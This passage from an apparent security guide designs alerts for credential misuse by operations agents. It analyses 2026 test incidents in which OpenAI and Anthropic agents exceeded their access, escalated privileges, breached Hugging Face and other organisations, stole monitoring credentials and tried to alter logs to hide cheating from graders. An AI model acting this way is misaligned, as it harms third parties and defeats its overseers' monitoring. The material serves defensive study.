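The limiter reports the agent's own failed logins, so a failed login with no matching report comes from a person, another program or an agent that has bypassed the limiter. If the agent shares an account with engineers, their typing mistakes will raise this alert too. If the agent has its own account, every unmatched failure deserves attention.

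An alert for every host that an agent hasn't contacted before would soon become a nuisance. If each of 1,000 agents contacts a new host once every 20 days, engineers will receive 50 alerts a day. Alerting them only when an agent logs in to a host that isn't on its task's list avoids nearly all of these.

The third alert covers the time after a task ends but before its credential expires. Suppose the agent uses a 30-minute SSH certificate issued at 13:57 and finishes its work at 14:17. A login with that certificate at 14:22 would still succeed, but the task identifier in the host's log would belong to a task that had already ended.

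Alerts work better when they query structured fields than when they search text. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for safety checks related to a simulated attack and got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A query on the corresponding structured field returned only that one. They designed both the attack and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

An agent may reach 20 hosts in the ten minutes an engineer takes to respond. When an agent tries to log in to a host outside its task, the broker should therefore refuse the login and suspend the agent immediately. If a restart is already in progress, the broker should let it finish before suspending the agent, because stopping halfway could leave the web service down.

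## Incidents in which agents used credentials beyond their task

Some of the most detailed public accounts of agents misusing credentials come from security tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026. Both companies had switched off safeguards that their customers' agents normally run with, to measure what the models could do without them. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how often an operations agent would misuse credentials. But the accounts include dates and times, and they show which credentials the agents used, who noticed and, in several cases, how long the access lasted.

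### A shared credential on OpenAI's package server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes with little or no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, many sandboxes shared a credential for the server.

On 12 May, an agent couldn't reach a database file it needed for its task, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes, replied and added their own, until the server had become a message board. The shared credential let them write files as well as read them, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

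On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes they had used the token to create two administrator accounts. An expiry time on the token would not have removed those accounts.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, when agents scanned OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to a security test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days, until their activity crashed the server and responders investigating the outage found the intrusion. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

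OpenAI stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July, the server issued the agents anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the agents attacked anyone else.

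### From public tokens to Hugging Face's production keys

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. OpenAI had not given them an account there, but on 10 July one agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the platform and posted the tokens on the message board.

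At 04:38 UTC the next day, a malicious dataset made one of Hugging Face's production servers return its environment variables, which included production credentials. Agents posted the credentials on the message board 26 minutes later. They went on to run their own commands on the servers and collect more credentials, including temporary cloud credentials, a VPN key and a key for signing identity tokens. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

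The damage to customers was small. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, according to the summary of Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) analyses the same timeline. Delinea sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in treating the breach as a credential problem. Delinea divides the attack into 12 steps and classes 10 as reads of something already stored on a system, mostly credentials. A single object in the cluster's secret store held 136 keys. One of the stolen credentials belonged to an access broker that used it for many clusters, so the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within a second. The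 shared svc-ops account creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

The agents used some credentials long after they had obtained them.

| Credential | Agents obtained it | Agents used it later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password with no expiry | 11 July, 04:38 at the earliest | 11 July, 19:59 | Up to 15 hours |
| VPN key | 11 July, 20:18 | 11 July, 21:23, or 12 July, 22:59 | 1 hour or 27 hours |
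| Package server's signing key | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July | 6 days |

The time for the database login and the earlier time for the VPN key come from Delinea, and the other times come from OpenAI. The two accounts may describe different uses of the VPN key, because Delinea says the agents enrolled 181 devices with it.

### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the company's security data for signs of trouble, and that a combination of signals exposed the attack. By that date, the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials but didn't know which model the attacker was using. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's software connected the signals correctly but didn't escalate the alert. The agents had moved through the clusters over a weekend.

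The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. It couldn't have done this from its own logs alone. While responding to the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, then matched those logs with records from its own platform.

The recovered logs also referred to stolen credentials, which made them risky to share. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with outside providers' commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials inside the company.

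OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, nine days after the first production credentials had leaked. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI's package server and the agents' storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If both companies had logged key IDs or similar references, they could have matched the credentials without handling any secrets.

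### A stolen signing key used again

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign tokens and made themselves an administrator token with it. Six days later, agents running on a different model found signing-key material and token-forging code in a part of the server that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token in a separate test run, without needing any access the earlier agents had left open.

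OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual identity requests. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the company's cloud secret store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. An agent had created an administrator account at 16:48, and it lasted until 00:55 the next morning.

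This part of the account comes from OpenAI alone. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the events of 19 July.

### Three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding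 between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Early on, Claude had considered whether the registry was real, but had convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

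In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page. It stopped after identifying the application as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident was in April, at least 88 days before the notice. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic doesn't say how long the stolen credentials stayed valid.

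### What each control would have done

In the table, "documented" means the companies' accounts of the incidents show the effect directly. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the control works and the order of events, but nobody tested it.

| Control | OpenAI's package server | Hugging Face | The three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction and build checks | Nothing (inferred) | Might have delayed the start (inferred) | Might have closed one way in (inferred) |
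| Short credential lifetimes | Did not remove accounts the agents had created (documented) | Would have shortened some access (inferred) | Would have limited later use of stolen credentials (inferred) |
| A broker for credentials | Might have prevented the first misuse (inferred) | Would have kept some keys out of reach (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) |
| Cooldowns after failed logins | Nothing (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Might have slowed password guessing (inferred) |
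| Audit trail | Recorded it and raised alerts (documented) | Recorded it and helped identify the source (documented) | Recorded it, but nobody looked for months (documented) |

Redaction would have made little difference at Hugging Face, because the agents took most of the important credentials from places where servers store them for use. At the start, scanning uploaded datasets for the platform's own tokens might have helped, because Hugging Face could have found and revoked the 14 exposed ones. The agents might then have found another account or created one, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. Filtering the agents' traffic for stolen keys would have been unreliable, since they split and encrypted much of what they sent.

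The debug page in Anthropic's third incident is closer to the leaks that redaction prevents. If the application had masked credentials before displaying them, the model couldn't have read them there. But the model also attacked the database through a flaw in how the application handled input, so it might have got in anyway.

A one-hour password lifetime would probably have stopped the database login at Hugging Face if the agents had relied on their first copy of the password. But they were running commands on the server by then and could have read a new one. Expiry alone could not shut the agents out of the temporary cloud credentials either, because their control script uploaded a server's current credentials each time it started there. Short lifetimes help more once an attacker can no longer reach the place where new credentials arrive.

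Agents could also make credentials for themselves. According to Delinea, they used Hugging Face's own cluster to issue tokens that lasted 24 hours. An attacker with a stolen signing key can create tokens without an issuer and choose an expiry time that the receiving system will accept. Five-minute tokens would therefore not have prevented the events of 19 July. To prevent them, OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key after 13 July, but it hadn't yet discovered the theft.

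A broker that only let agents download packages could have prevented them from writing notes with the shared credential. But after OpenAI removed that credential from new sandboxes, the agents got past the package server by exploiting flaws in it, and a broker can have the same kind of flaw. At Hugging Face, a well-designed broker could have kept production keys out of the server's environment variables, so that the first malicious dataset returned less. Hugging Face's existing access broker made the breach worse because its shared credential opened so many clusters. In Anthropic's tests, the agents took credentials from strangers' systems, which a broker for Claude's own credentials would not have affected.

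Login cooldowns would not have helped at OpenAI or Hugging Face, because the logins that mattered used valid credentials and succeeded. Anthropic mentions weak passwords among the basic techniques Claude used, but doesn't say how many guesses Claude made. A limiter that Claude couldn't bypass could have slowed repeated guesses against one account. But a model that scans 9,000 targets may try each one only once, and then a per-account limit would never take effect. Blocking connections to hosts outside the exercise would have been much more effective.

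The audit trail could have shortened OpenAI's incidents if people had acted on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before agents obtained Hugging Face's production credentials, and responders had already correctly linked it to the test. Stopping that test might not have prevented the breach, because agents in other runs had learned similar methods. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

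Anthropic had transcripts of every run it reviewed, and once it looked for this behaviour, it found three incidents in about a day. At least one had gone unnoticed for three months or more. The transcripts also recorded the models' reasoning, which helped Anthropic distinguish a model that had mistaken the internet for a simulation from one that continued after recognising that a system was real. This reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, because the reasons a model gives for its actions may not be the real ones.

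OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed to change the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, which is direct evidence for keeping the audit trail out of the agent's reach. The theft of the monitoring sensors' credentials on 19 July suggests that agents and monitoring systems were less completely separated elsewhere.

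### How often models go beyond the access they were given

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how readily Claude uses credentials it finds, because many of the runs may not have contained any. It also covers only tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports a much higher rate for a broader behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found that five leading models tried to cheat in 8% to 14% of its security tests, which it considers a lower bound. About half of the cheating runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach, included an attack on a system other than the intended target. If its cheating rate was within the reported range, it attacked the wrong system in roughly 4%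 to 7% of runs. Those attacks didn't necessarily involve credentials, so it could have used a found credential in fewer runs.

The difficulty of the task seems to matter a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

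(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The agent restarting the web service could face a similar situation if it can't log in to host 20 with the password it has. Giving it a clear way to report that it can't finish may make it less likely to look for another password, though OpenAI didn't test this.

The safeguards on customers' agents appear to help. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran in a production framework with its usual instructions. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the remaining risk is hard to judge. If the starting rate were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or one run in 1,000. A company that runs thousands of restart jobs a day could still see such an attack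 every day.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI's clearest change to credentials was to remove the shared credential from new sandboxes in early July. After the July breach, it cut the sandboxes off from the package server. Its later plan mostly covers isolation and monitoring. Risky code must now run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machine and the cluster, and OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. The plan doesn't set new limits on how long credentials last.

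OpenAI has also expanded automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, responders to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

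At Hugging Face, by contrast, production credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after they first leaked, so a notice that took 30 minutes would have come too late to prevent the posting. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected earlier activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for.

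Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. Serious alerts now page a responder within minutes, including at weekends. Delinea adds that the company has blocked programs in its clusters from reading their host's temporary cloud credentials, which removes one of the steps the agents used to gain wider access.

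Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check the environments that outside companies build for it more carefully. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, also mentions organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. Anthropic thinks a simpler measure, a prompt stating which systems were part of the exercise, might have kept Claude off the internet. For an infrastructure agent, the list of 40 hosts could go into the prompt as well as into the broker's rules.
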